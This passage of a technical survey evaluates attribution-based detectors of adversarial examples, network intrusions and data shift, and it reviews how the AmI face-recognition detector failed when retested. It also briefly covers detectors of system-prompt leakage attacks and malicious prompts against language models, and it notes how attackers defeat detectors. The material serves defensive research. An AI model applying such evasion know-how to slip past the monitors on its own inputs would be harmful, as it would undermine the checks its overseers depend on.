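| PGD | 0 | 790 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| DeepFool | 96 | 3,351 | 0.999 | 0.969 |

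The SHAP detector raised 45 false alarms and the baseline 265. These are the best figures for any detector in this area, but the choice of data may explain them. According to its formula, the training set contains only the fingerprints of connections whose true label is malicious. If Sharma and colleagues chose the test connections in the same way, the classifier would have classified most of the unaltered ones as malicious and the successfully altered ones as benign. The sum of a fingerprint's Shapley values reveals the classifier's prediction, so the autoencoder could have done very well just by detecting the change in prediction.

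That would not work on a real network, where most traffic is benign and is classified as benign for good reasons. An autoencoder trained only on malicious fingerprints might flag nearly all of it. A convincing test would include ordinary benign traffic and a second autoencoder trained on the 39 raw features.

Some of the altered connections may also be impossible under network protocols. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, attacked a similar classifier and then corrected the altered connections to obey those protocols. FGSM's success rate fell from 63.7% to 51.5%, and PGD's from 74.6% to 58.8%. A simple rule check might catch many of the attacks that a detector appears to recognise by their attributions.

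### Comparing batches of tabular data

Sometimes no single input looks odd, but the data as a whole have changed since training. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, detect such changes in tabular data by comparing the Shapley values of new data with those of held-out data from the original population. They train a logistic regression to tell which dataset each row of Shapley values came from. An AUROC close to 0.5 on unseen rows means that the features contribute to the model's output in much the same way in both datasets. If the AUROC is higher, the regression's weights show which features' contributions have changed.

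Three artificial examples show how this differs from watching the raw features or the model's predictions:

- A model adds two features. In the original data the first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data they swap ranges. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but each feature's contribution has moved by 1.
- The outcome is the product of two features that were independent in the original data and have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Each feature looks unchanged on its own, and tests on 50,000 rows gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The same tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.
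- A feature that has no bearing on the outcome increases by 1. Tests detected the change in the feature, but found none in the predictions or the Shapley values.

The second result is easy to derive. If a model multiplies two independent features that each average 0, the Shapley value of each is x₁x₂/2. Its average rises from 0 to 0.1 when the correlation rises to 0.2. The average prediction also rises, from 0 to 0.2, so monitoring the predictions would have detected the change too. Only the Shapley values give the desired answer in all three examples, provided that one wants no alarm when a feature the model doesn't use changes, though someone looking for a broken sensor might want that alarm.

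Mougan and colleagues also tried the method on US census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then compared its Shapley values with those for each state in 2018. California in 2018 differed least from the original data and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of citizenship status. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that the result depends on the model. A shift that clearly affected complex models did not affect decision trees with one or two levels.

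The method can't show whether predictions have become worse. If people with the same recorded characteristics begin to commute differently, neither the features nor the Shapley values change, and only new labels can reveal the error. The method also tests a whole batch at once, so it would be more useful to a developer deciding whether to retrain a model than to an operator deciding whether to block one input.

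### Sorting flagged inputs into kinds

A clustering algorithm can group flagged inputs that have similar attribution scores, without needing labels. The scores are useful for this because they are all in the units of the model's output, which makes a packet count and a duration directly comparable. Features that the model ignores also get scores near zero, so they have little effect on the grouping.

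There is little evidence that such groups match real kinds of anomaly. Fidel and colleagues took the scatter of different attacks in their UMAP plots as a good sign for detecting new attacks, but it is a bad sign for sorting attacks into types. Keenan and colleagues' clusters of loss records help separate triggered images from clean ones, but that is easier than telling several unknown attacks apart.

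Sharma and colleagues ranked the 39 traffic features by their average attribution before and after each attack. Under PGD, the time between packets rose from 33rd place to 4th and the Telnet indicator from 37th to 10th, so altered traffic seems to have an unusual profile. But their figures for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for every feature. The two attacks work so differently that this must be a copying error, so the ranking can't show whether each attack has its own profile.

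Grouping anomalies could help an analyst. Suppose a system flags 100 network connections overnight, and a clustering algorithm divides them into two groups by how much each feature contributed to the anomaly score.

| Feature | Group A (70 connections) | Group B (30 connections) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection requests | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Packets per second | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Bytes sent out | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Time between packets | 0.1 | 0.4 |

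Instead of investigating 100 separate alarms, the analyst can now ask why some machines are making so many connection requests and why so much data is leaving the network. Group A looks like an intruder scanning for weak points, and group B looks like data theft. But the company's own security scanner would produce the same profile as an intruder, and a faulty device that keeps trying to connect might too.

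The analyst looks up where the connections came from. In group A, 62 came from the company's scanner and 8 from a laptop that has no reason to scan anything. Only the laptop's connections were an attack. All 30 in group B, which had looked like theft, came from a harmless backup service that started running the day before.

Grouping saved time here, but checking only a small sample of group A would have been risky. If the analyst had checked ten connections at random, there was a 27% chance that all ten would have come from the company's scanner. The analyst might then have dismissed the whole group as harmless, including the eight connections that didn't come from the scanner.

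A cluster groups inputs to which the model responded similarly, but different causes can produce the same response. The number of clusters may not mean much either, since k-means, a common algorithm, returns as many groups as the user asks for, even if the data have no natural divisions. To diagnose a cluster, the analyst needed the source of each connection, which a detector's features may not include. In *UNAD+*, Alzubi and Stahl (2026) removed addresses and ports from one of their datasets because these are not a stable guide to attacks, so explanations of their system's verdicts on those data cannot include them.

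### Explaining a verdict after the fact

UNAD+ looks for unknown network attacks in two stages. The first uses 100 detectors trained only on benign traffic. Half use the local outlier factor and half use isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat a point as anomalous if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The detectors vote, and those that did better on validation data count for more. In the second stage, a random forest checks the results. LIME then explains the random forest's output by randomly changing a connection's features, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple formula whose weights serve as attribution scores.

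The explanation is therefore not used in detection, and it does not cover the first stage, which is the stage that can detect an unknown attack. The random forest learns from connections that the first stage classified correctly. To select those connections, someone has to know or check their true labels, and by then the attack is no longer unknown.

Alzubi and Stahl report that the second stage cut the false-alarm rate on CICIDS2017, a standard dataset, from 11.34% to 0.18%, but their figures for another dataset, NSL-KDD, suggest that this is too optimistic. On NSL-KDD, the first stage misclassified 2,383 of 35,140 test connections. Alzubi and Stahl ran the random forest on those mistakes alone, and it classified 74.02% of them correctly, which leaves 619 errors. That gives an accuracy of 98.24% over all the test connections, exactly what they report for the complete system. The same calculation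 reproduces the accuracy on CICIDS2017. The reported results thus seem to depend on the random forest seeing only the first stage's mistakes, which no operator could arrange without already knowing which verdicts were wrong. In real use, the random forest would also see connections that the first stage had classified correctly, and it would misclassify some of them.

The limits of the second stage are clearer with rare attacks. On CICIDS2017, it had only 13 examples of cross-site scripting, 8 of infiltration and 1 of SQL injection to learn from, and it did not improve the detection of web attacks or infiltration.

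Alzubi and Stahl judged the explanations by reading examples, and found that they pointed to sensible features and stayed broadly the same when regenerated. They also trained a decision tree to imitate the random forest, and it gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time. This makes the tree a good summary of the forest, but it doesn't show that the forest is right or that the tree helps an analyst. Explanations of misclassified attacks were readable too, so an analyst can't use readability to tell a wrong verdict from a right one, though a developer who already knows that a verdict was wrong can learn from its explanation.

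Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, also explain verdicts without changing them. NERO's relevance maps highlight regions of an image, whereas Choi and colleagues use concepts such as "furry dog skin". Each concept is a direction in the activations of a hidden layer. They learn up to 100 such directions, describe an image by its scores along them, and rebuild the layer's activations from those scores. They then run the classifier and the detector on the rebuilt activations. If the detector works as well as before, the concepts capture what it relies on. Their measure of this, called detection completeness, is

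(AUROC with concepts − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

A detector whose AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.86 has a completeness of 0.36/0.40, or 0.9.

They tested five detectors, including softmax confidence, the energy score and Mahalanobis distance, on a classifier of 50 kinds of animal. Concepts that were learned only to explain the classifier preserved almost all of its accuracy (a completeness of 0.977) but much less of the energy score's ability to recognise photographs of places as OOD (0.671). When they also trained the concepts to reproduce the detector's scores, completeness for the detector rose to at least 0.943. So if a system shows an attribution map beside an alarm, a map that explains why the classifier labelled an image "dolphin" may not explain why the detector rejected it.

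Such an explanation could show what training data to add. In one example, the classifier labelled a horse as a collie, and the detector flagged the image as OOD because its concept scores did not resemble those of collies. The scores did not resemble those of typical horses either, since the main concepts for that class included a round brown body. Choi and colleagues suggest adding more horses of other colours to the training data. They consider another mistake understandable, in which the detector accepted a photograph from the places dataset as a collie because it did contain something like dog fur.

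The explanations describe how far an image departs from the normal profile of a class, so for an unknown anomaly they can show that the object lacks dolphin skin but not what it is. Choi and colleagues also needed 30,000 images without any of the 50 animals to learn the concepts. They trained the concepts to give clearly different scores to accepted and rejected images, but found that separating the scores too much made the concepts less complete and less coherent, so a very clear explanation may be less accurate.

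### An explanation that led to a repair

In *X-WAD*, Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026) provide the best evidence that explanations can help people act. They trained two language models on normal requests to a web server. The model estimates the probability of each token in a new request, and the anomaly score is the average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability) over all tokens. On the analyst's screen, each token is coloured according to its surprise. Because the score is an average, each token's contribution to it is exact, and the explanation needs almost no extra computation.

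The models missed 24% and 15% of attacks. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin examined the missed attacks and found that the models had given low surprise scores to an obvious attempt to read a server's password file. They suspected that the same text was in the "normal" training data, searched for it and found it. They repeated this for other attacks and concluded that about 13.8% of the dataset was mislabeled. After they corrected the labels and retrained the models, the miss rates fell to 3% and 2%.

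Part of the improvement may come from a change in the test set. It contains all requests labelled as attacks, so it presumably now includes the relabelled ones, and Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin checked only some of these by hand. They also started from attacks they knew the models had missed. With unknown attacks, an analyst would have to search accepted requests for anything suspicious, as they suggest, and would need to recognise an attack on sight.

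The next table separates the systems that use explanations to detect anomalies from those that add an explanation to a verdict.

| System | What produces the verdict | What the explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Ko and Lim | Error in rebuilding a saliency map | Detects |
| Sharma and colleagues | Error in rebuilding Shapley values | Detects |
| Mougan and colleagues | Classifier of Shapley values from two batches | Detects and shows which features changed |
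| Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin | Average surprise of the tokens | Detects and shows where the surprise lies |
| Alzubi and Stahl | Voting detectors, then a random forest | Explains the random forest's verdict |
| Choi and colleagues | An existing OOD detector | Explains the detector's verdict |

### How explanations can mislead

LIME and SHAP both explain a model by running it on altered inputs, but many alterations of network data produce connections that couldn't exist. For instance, a connection that does not use TCP can't carry TCP flags, and its shortest packet can't be longer than its average packet. Models aren't trained on such inputs, so their outputs for them may be arbitrary. Two models that agree on every real connection can therefore receive different explanations. El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the explanation method uses only inputs that satisfy the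 constraints on real connections.

One study compared standard LIME with a version that follows protocol rules, using three types of classifier on four datasets. In six of the 12 combinations, standard LIME chose the same top features on every run. The lists from the rule-following version overlapped by only 0.575 on average, where 1 means identical. An analyst who reruns standard LIME to check an explanation may therefore be reassured by consistency that comes from how LIME samples.

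Following the rules did not make LIME more faithful to the model. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with average values and measured how well the attribution scores matched the change in output. For neural networks, the average correlation was 0.28 with standard LIME and −0.07 with the rule-following version. The sign of the average correlation changed in five of the 12 combinations. The measure also has a weakness, because replacing features with averages can create impossible connections too.

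Explanation methods also give conflicting results. For the same neural network on NSL-KDD, the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137, so an analyst's next step could depend on which method they used. Neither version of LIME was good at identifying what an attacker had changed. The standard version ranked an altered feature first in 6.4% of cases, and the rule-following version did so in 15.2%. An altered feature ranked in the top three in only 20% and 38.4% of cases, respectively.

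These results show how an analyst could be misled, but not how often it happens. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test their explanations on analysts, and Choi and colleagues did not run a user study, although they call one the ultimate test. Such a study would have to give people the same flagged inputs with and without explanations, include some wrong verdicts, and count their correct decisions.

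## Do the detectors work on attack types they have not seen?

An analyst can investigate an unfamiliar attack only if a detector flags it. High scores on familiar attacks are weak evidence that it will, so it matters how far each test departs from the detector's training data. A test can change:

1. only the inputs, keeping the same attack and settings;
2. the attack's settings, such as how much it may change each pixel;
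3. the attack itself, by using an algorithm kept out of training (a held-out attack);
4. the class of anomaly, for example from adversarial examples to backdoors;
5. the model or the source of the data.

Each change is usually harder to handle than the one before it, though ML-LOO was an exception. Every attack is new to a detector trained only on normal inputs, but its designers may still have chosen its design because it worked on the attacks they tested.

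### Leaving out one attack at a time

To test SHAP signatures on new attacks, Fidel and colleagues grouped their attacked images by algorithm and distance measure. For each combination, such as PGD with L2 distance, they trained a new detector on all the other attacks and tested it on that combination. Each test set had equal numbers of normal and attacked images.

| Dataset | AUROC, known attacks | AUROC, held-out attacks |
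|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.966 | 0.965 |
| MNIST | 0.967 | 0.973 |

Leaving an attack out of training does not seem to have made the detector worse at catching it. The slight rise on MNIST probably comes from differences between the test sets. Fidel and colleagues conclude that their detector captures an intrinsic property of adversarial examples.

The test is weaker than it sounds because the training data can still contain attacks similar to the missing pair. If PGD with L2 distance is missing, the detector may still have learned from PGD with L∞ distance and from BIM, of which PGD is a variation. A stricter test would remove FGSM, BIM and PGD together, under every distance measure.

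Detectors can transfer easily between closely related attacks. The detector in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which does not use attribution, was trained on FGSM alone and averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. But five of the eight attacks in the study have names ending in "FGSM", and two of the others, BIM and PGD, are iterative versions of FGSM.

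The effect of each change is clearer for an earlier detector in Fidel and colleagues' survey of related work, which did somewhat worse when the attack's distance measure changed and worse still when the algorithm changed too. This detector adds noise to an image and examines how the logits respond. It was trained on PGD attacks that used L∞ distance, and it caught 99.1% of those with 0.2% false alarms. It caught 96.1% of PGD attacks that used L2 distance, with 1% false alarms, and 91.6% of attacks from a different algorithm, C&W, with 4.8% false alarms.

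The survey's activation-based detector had "much lower" scores on attacks it had not seen than on known ones. SHAP signatures may therefore transfer better to new attacks than activations do, but the two detectors were tested on different attacks.

An overall AUROC can also be high when the detector does poorly on one type of attack. If a detector scored 0.99 on nine attacks and 0.75 on a tenth, its average would be 0.966, but an attacker who knew the individual scores would choose the tenth. Fidel and colleagues report high detection rates for "most attacks" at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which implies that the rates were lower for some attacks.

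### ML-LOO on new attacks

Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO and the other detectors only on C&W attacks, then tested them on five other attacks. This is a harder test than training on many attacks and leaving one out. The next table gives the AUROCs for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. For comparison, it also includes ML-LOO's AUROC when trained on the test attack itself.

| Test attack | KD+BU | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO | ML-LOO trained on the test attack |
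|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.618 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Boundary | 0.676 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| JSMA | 0.614 | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| PGD | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.818 | 0.879 | 0.953 |
| FGSM | 0.673 | 0.610 | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.997 |

The PGD images seem to come from the version of the attack with varied limits on pixel changes, since KD+BU's scores on them exactly match its scores on that version. The right comparison for ML-LOO's 0.879 is therefore 0.953, its score after training on that version, not the 0.999 it reached on ordinary PGD.

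After training on C&W, ML-LOO detected 48% of the PGD attacks and only 14% of the FGSM attacks, with 5% false alarms. The three other methods detected slightly more of the FGSM attacks, with Mahalanobis best at 22%. When ML-LOO was trained on FGSM, it detected 99% of them. PGD and FGSM are the two L∞ attacks, so these results don't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that every method trained on C&W can detect an unknown attack, even one that uses L∞ distance.

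The likely reason is that the attacks differ in how far past the class boundary they move the image. C&W, DeepFool and Boundary all search for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, so they tend to stop close to the boundary. JSMA can also stop as soon as the label changes. FGSM and PGD can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount and may move the image well past the boundary. For a detector that measures uncertainty, DeepFool is therefore similar to C&W, even though the two algorithms work differently.

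LID, which uses only activations, did almost as well as ML-LOO on the three attacks where transfer succeeded. ML-LOO had a clearer lead on PGD and FGSM, but no detector did well on either. Attribution therefore helped somewhat with unfamiliar attacks.

### Changing the settings of a known attack

Yang and colleagues also varied the settings within a single type of attack. In the C&W tests described earlier, they trained the detectors on attacks with required leads between 1 and 29, then tested them on required leads of 0 and 50. For PGD, they trained the detectors on per-pixel limits from 1/255 to 8/255 and tested them on 0.005 and 0.03, which are close to the two ends of that range.

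| Training attacks | Test attacks | KD+BU | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, no lead | C&W, no lead | 0.623 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| C&W, varied leads | C&W, no lead | 0.623 | 0.445 | 0.641 | 0.711 |
| C&W, varied leads | C&W, lead of 50 | 0.829 | 0.816 | 0.966 | 0.988 |
| PGD, limit of 0.03 | PGD, limit of 0.03 | 0.834 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.999 |
| PGD, varied limits | PGD, limit of 0.03 | 0.834 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
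| PGD, varied limits | PGD, limit of 0.005 | 0.606 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.767 |

The first two rows seem to use the same test images and differ only in the training attacks. Switching to varied leads reduced ML-LOO's AUROC by 0.284, more than it lost on any new algorithm. LID went from near-perfect to worse than guessing. KD+BU did not change, presumably because it doesn't learn from attacked images.

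So a detector can fail on an attack that its designers would count as known. More varied training data did not prevent this, and in the C&W case it caused the failure. Fidel and colleagues chose attack settings at random, which gave their detector a wide range to learn from. But the held-out attacks had random settings too, so we cannot tell from their results how the detector would handle settings outside that range.

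### Unusual Shapley values in tabular data

Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, tested a rule that needs no examples of attacks. For each class and each input feature, they recorded the lowest and highest Shapley values among normal training examples. An attacked example counts as anomalous if any of its Shapley values falls outside the range for the predicted class.

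They computed attribution scores for input features, and their models were all built from decision trees, which have no neurons, so the results are only indirect evidence about attribution signatures.

The study covers three datasets, four models and seven attacks. Two of the attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, query the model repeatedly. The other five create the altered example on a substitute neural network and differ in how they choose which features to change. The next table gives the share of successful attacks with at least one anomalous Shapley value, across the 28 combinations of model and attack for each dataset.

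| Dataset | Features | Share of attacks flagged | Combinations under 7% | Combinations under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful users on Twitter | 115 | 22% to 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Intensive care patients | 74 | 0% to 29% | 22 | 6 |
| Video transmission quality | 23 | 0% to 90% | 14 | 7 |

On the intensive care data, most attacks left every Shapley value within its normal range. Detection depended as much on the model as on the attack. On the video data, the rule flagged 88% of HopSkipJump attacks on a random forest but 1.5% of those on LightGBM, which is also a tree-based model.

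Itzhakev and colleagues also ran an isolation forest on the feature values themselves. It flagged 95% to 97% of Boundary attacks on the intensive care data, with false alarms below 5%. The Shapley rule flagged 29% of them for one model and no more than 4.1% for the other three. On the video data, the isolation forest flagged almost none of the attacks created on a substitute network, while the Shapley rule flagged up to 90%, depending on the attack and the model.

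The high rates on the Twitter data may partly reflect false alarms. About 400 of the dataset's 544 hateful users are in the training data. If a new hateful user resembles these 400, each of that user's Shapley values has a 2 in 401 chance of being higher or lower than all of theirs. With 115 features, the rule would flag 44% of normal hateful users if the features varied independently, and fewer if they are correlated. The same calculation for patients who died in intensive care, with about 5,900 in training and 74 features, gives 2.5%.

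The rule also checks one feature at a time, so it can't detect an unusual combination of values that are each normal. A Mahalanobis distance, or an autoencoder like those Ko and Lim trained on saliency maps, might detect more attacks from the same Shapley values.

### Attacks on a robust classifier

EleutherAI tried some of its language model detectors on attacked images in an exploratory experiment. On a standard image classifier, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a robust classifier, which is trained to give the same answer when an image changes slightly, Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance.

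For the attribution features, EleutherAI used attribution patching to estimate how the output would change if the activations were averaged along their main directions of variation. On the standard classifier, the results depended heavily on the layer. On the robust classifier, attribution did marginally better than chance at most layers, which gave it a slight advantage over activations, but one too small to be useful in practice.

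Fidel and colleagues' idea that attacks work through fragile features may explain this. A robust classifier relies less on such features, so a successful attack has to alter robust ones, and the network may then process the image as it would an ordinary member of the wrong class. It is also possible that many of the attacks failed to change the robust classifier's answer, which would have left little to detect.

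If the explanation is right, such detectors may help least where developers have already taken precautions against attacks. This would matter less than it seems, because fewer attacks would succeed there.

### Leaving out whole families

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 leave larger groups of attacks out of training, mostly with detectors that don't use attribution. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained NeuroTrace, their graph detector, on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tested it on black-box attacks, which work without access to the classifier's internals. They then did the reverse. The AUROC was at least 0.997 for all six attacks.

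Each of these scores seems to come from only 30 normal and 30 attacked images, since the detection rates are all multiples of one thirtieth. The two families also use the same distance measure and the same very large limit on pixel changes, so the detector may be recognising the size of the change.

The same paper gives figures for CIGA, a 2024 detector that does use neuron attribution. CIGA uses LRP to find the neurons that matter for normal inputs and trains only on those inputs, so every attack is new to it. It detected 99% of FGSM attacks, 94% to 96% of the three black-box attacks, and 90% of both PGD attacks and those from APGD, a stronger variant of PGD. These rates are encouraging, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate with them. It reports higher detection rates for NeuroTrace, but those for FGSM, PGD and APGD match the accuracies NeuroTrace reached after training on all six attacks,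 so the comparison is unfair to CIGA.

Results on language model prompts vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers prompts designed to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Its detector caught 99.98% of attacks from four held-out families and raised no false alarms. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports a detector based on changes in the model's uncertainty, with an average F1 score of only 0.45 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect score is 1. A simpler detector did about as well. Held-out tests vary in difficulty because some attack families resemble each other far more than others do.

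### New models and new sources of data

Even a test on a new attack family usually takes its normal inputs from the same source as the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters for detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin trained logistic regressions on a language model's activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

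Some of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a detector can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Seven standard remedies, including rebalancing the training data and removing the directions that identify the dataset, failed to close the gap.

The detector also raises more false alarms on normal data from new sources. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of ordinary emails from the company Enron when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not. Results also varied between models. On one unfamiliar set of attacks, hidden in the output of software tools, the detector caught 98.9% with Llama and none with Qwen-3.5-2B, a smaller model.

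Fomin tested activations rather than attribution scores, but attribution signatures could have the same weakness. In Fidel and colleagues' held-out tests, the normal images always came from the same dataset as the training images, so this kind of shift could not appear.

A trained detector can miss even more attacks when it is moved to another classifier. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained detectors on two attacks against one image classifier, then tested them on other attacks, first against the same classifier and then against a different one. A baseline labelled MD, presumably Mahalanobis distance, caught 51% of C&W attacks on the original classifier and 17% on the new one. On another attack, its detection rate fell from 85% to 10%. The paper's own method, which does not use attribution, still caught at least 93%.

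### How the results compare

The next table arranges the main results by what changed between training and testing. Figures are AUROCs unless the table gives a percentage.

| What changed | Detector | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Fidel and colleagues | Attribution to neurons | 0.966 and 0.967 |
| Inputs only | Yang and colleagues, ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Attribution of neurons to pixels | 0.981 to 0.999 |
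| Settings | Yang and colleagues | Attribution of neurons to pixels | 0.711 to 0.996 |
| Attack, one pair left out | Fidel and colleagues | Attribution to neurons | 0.965 and 0.973 |
| Attack, trained on C&W only | Yang and colleagues | Attribution of neurons to pixels | 0.796 to 0.994 |
| Attack, trained on normal data only | Itzhakev and colleagues | Attribution to input features | 0% to 100% flagged |
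| Attack, trained on normal data only | CIGA | Attribution to neurons | 90% to 99% caught |
| Attack family | Ben Hmida and colleagues | Activations and weights | 0.997 or higher |
| Class of anomaly, refitted | EleutherAI, robust image classifier | Attribution to internal activations | Just above 0.5 |
| Class of anomaly, refitted | *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, attacked images in a batch | Attribution to trusted examples | 0.880 to 0.982 |
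| Model, refitted | Johnston and colleagues, LOF | Attribution to attention heads | 0.850 on Mistral, 0.730 on Llama |
| Dataset | Zhao and colleagues, arithmetic to word problems | Attribution graphs | 0.570 |
| Dataset | Fomin, Llama 3.1 8B | Activations | 0.912 |

"Refitted" means the researchers kept the method but gave it new normal examples from the new setting. EleutherAI, for instance, developed its methods on Mistral and planned to use Llama as a held-out model. Most of the drop from 0.850 to 0.730 comes from the three tasks that Llama never learned.

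A finished detector has no such help when it is applied to a new class of anomaly. Neither Fidel and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tried this, since they tested their detectors only on adversarial examples. Fidel and colleagues also left for future work whether their detector transfers to another classifier.

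## The AmI detector and what retesting showed

A detector can also fail on the attacks its designers tested when someone else repeats the test. The best-documented case is AmI, which detects adversarial inputs to face recognition networks. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018) reported that AmI caught 94% of adversarial examples from seven kinds of attack. Two later retests had very different results.

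### How AmI works

Tao and colleagues reasoned that a network should recognise a person by features people can see, such as the eyes and nose. An attack that leaves these features almost unchanged must work through neurons that respond to something else. AmI therefore strengthens the neurons tied to visible features, weakens the others, and flags the image if the network's answer changes.

To find the neurons tied to the nose, they pasted other people's noses into a photograph and kept the neurons whose activations changed by more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose into photographs of other people and kept the neurons whose activations changed by no more than the median. A neuron that passes both tests is a "witness" for the nose. They did the same for the mouth and each eye, using ten photographs. In VGG-Face, a widely used network with 64 to 4,096 neurons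 per layer, they found fewer than 20 witnesses for any feature in any layer. Using only one of the tests raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to between 20% and 31%.

This procedure measures how neurons respond to the input, not how much they contribute to the output. In that respect, AmI is closer to ML-LOO than to SHAP signatures.

The altered network multiplies the activation v of each witness by

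ε + 1 − exp(−(v − min) / (βσ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in the layer, min is presumably the lowest of them, and ε is 1.15. The setting β controls how quickly the multiplier rises from 1.15 towards its maximum of 2.15. For a witness 2 standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is 1.18 at the published β of 60 and 1.48 at a β of 5. A smaller β therefore changes the network more.

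Weakening is gentler, with a non-witness neuron 2 standard deviations above the witnesses' average losing only 2% of its activation. But AmI also trims the edges of these neurons' activation maps in some layers and stretches the rest back to the original size. Tao and colleagues do not report results without this step, so some of the detector's performance may come from a general distortion unrelated to facial features.

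### The published results

Tao and colleagues made 100 attacked images for each test, and AmI caught between 85% and 100% of them. It wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean photographs from one dataset and 9.0% from another. Feature squeezing, a rival method that reduces an image's colours and smooths it, caught 55% of the attacks and flagged 23% of the clean photographs in the first dataset.

Strengthening the witnesses without weakening the other neurons caught only 8% to 19% of attacks that add a patch or a pair of patterned glasses to the face. NeurIPS (2018) published comments from three reviewers. One asked why strengthening failed against these attacks, but none asked how AmI would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

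### Two retests

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% for untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer. Carlini also pointed out that Tao and colleagues had not stated a threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and may change, so it was hard to say exactly which attacks AmI was supposed to withstand.

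Ma (a different Ma) and Ye then ran the original code on the original attacked images. The table below compares their detection rates with the published ones. The wrong identity that the attacker chose was either the first in the network's list ("first") or the one after the correct identity ("next").

| Attack | Published, full detector | Published, weakening only | Retest, β = 60 | Retest, tuned β | Tuned value of β |
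|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 8 |
| Patch, next | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 12 |
| BIM | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 14 |

With the default setting, detection rates ranged from 0.19 to 0.66, compared with the 0.85 to 0.98 that Tao and colleagues had reported. Ma and Ye recovered the published figures only by choosing β separately for almost every attack. An operator could not do this, because it requires knowing the attack in advance.

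Ma and Ye conclude that the published results came from tuning β, but they adjusted β until the figures matched, so the exact match proves little. Someone tuning for high detection would have had no obvious reason to stop at 0.85 for the glasses. Tao and colleagues state that they chose β using 100 clean images, and the instructions published with their code don't mention separate settings for each attack.

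Another explanation is that weakening itself did much less in the retest than in the original experiments, and the third column of the table makes this likely. Weakening does not depend on β, and on its own it caught 94% of the "patch, first" attacks in the original paper. In the retest, the full detector caught 19%, and a poor choice of β could hardly cause such a drop. Ma and Ye do not report running weakening separately, a test that would have shown whether the published code differs from what Tao and colleagues originally ran. Either way, others could not reproduce the published results with the published code and settings.

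### Five possible outcomes

Ma and Ye sort the outcomes by comparing the person actually in the image, the original network's prediction and the altered network's prediction. In the next table, A, B and C stand for three different people. The last two columns count the outcomes in a further test, for which Ma and Ye made 6,705 images with the C&W attack.

| Truth | Original network | Altered network | Outcome | Images, β = 60 | Images, β = 5 |
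|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Correctly accepted | 4,241 | 437 |
| A | A | B | False alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
| A | B | A | Attack caught | 4 | 0 |
| A | B | B | Attack missed | 3 | 0 |
| A | B | C | Attack caught | 6 | 1,320 |

In the third case, the altered network recovers the right answer, as one would expect if it relied more on visible features. In the fifth, the two networks give different wrong answers, so AmI detects the attack even though neither network recognises the person.

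Ma and Ye reran the three missed attacks with β set to 5, and AmI detected all three. Ma had already argued in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023), a preprint withdrawn after nine days, that AmI can still detect Carlini's attack with a different setting.

### The cost in false alarms

The last column of the table gives the results for other images at this setting. The original network classified 5,385 of them correctly (437 + 4,948), and AmI flagged 4,948 of those, or 92%. A detector that flagged 92% of images at random would have a 78% chance of catching all three missed attacks.

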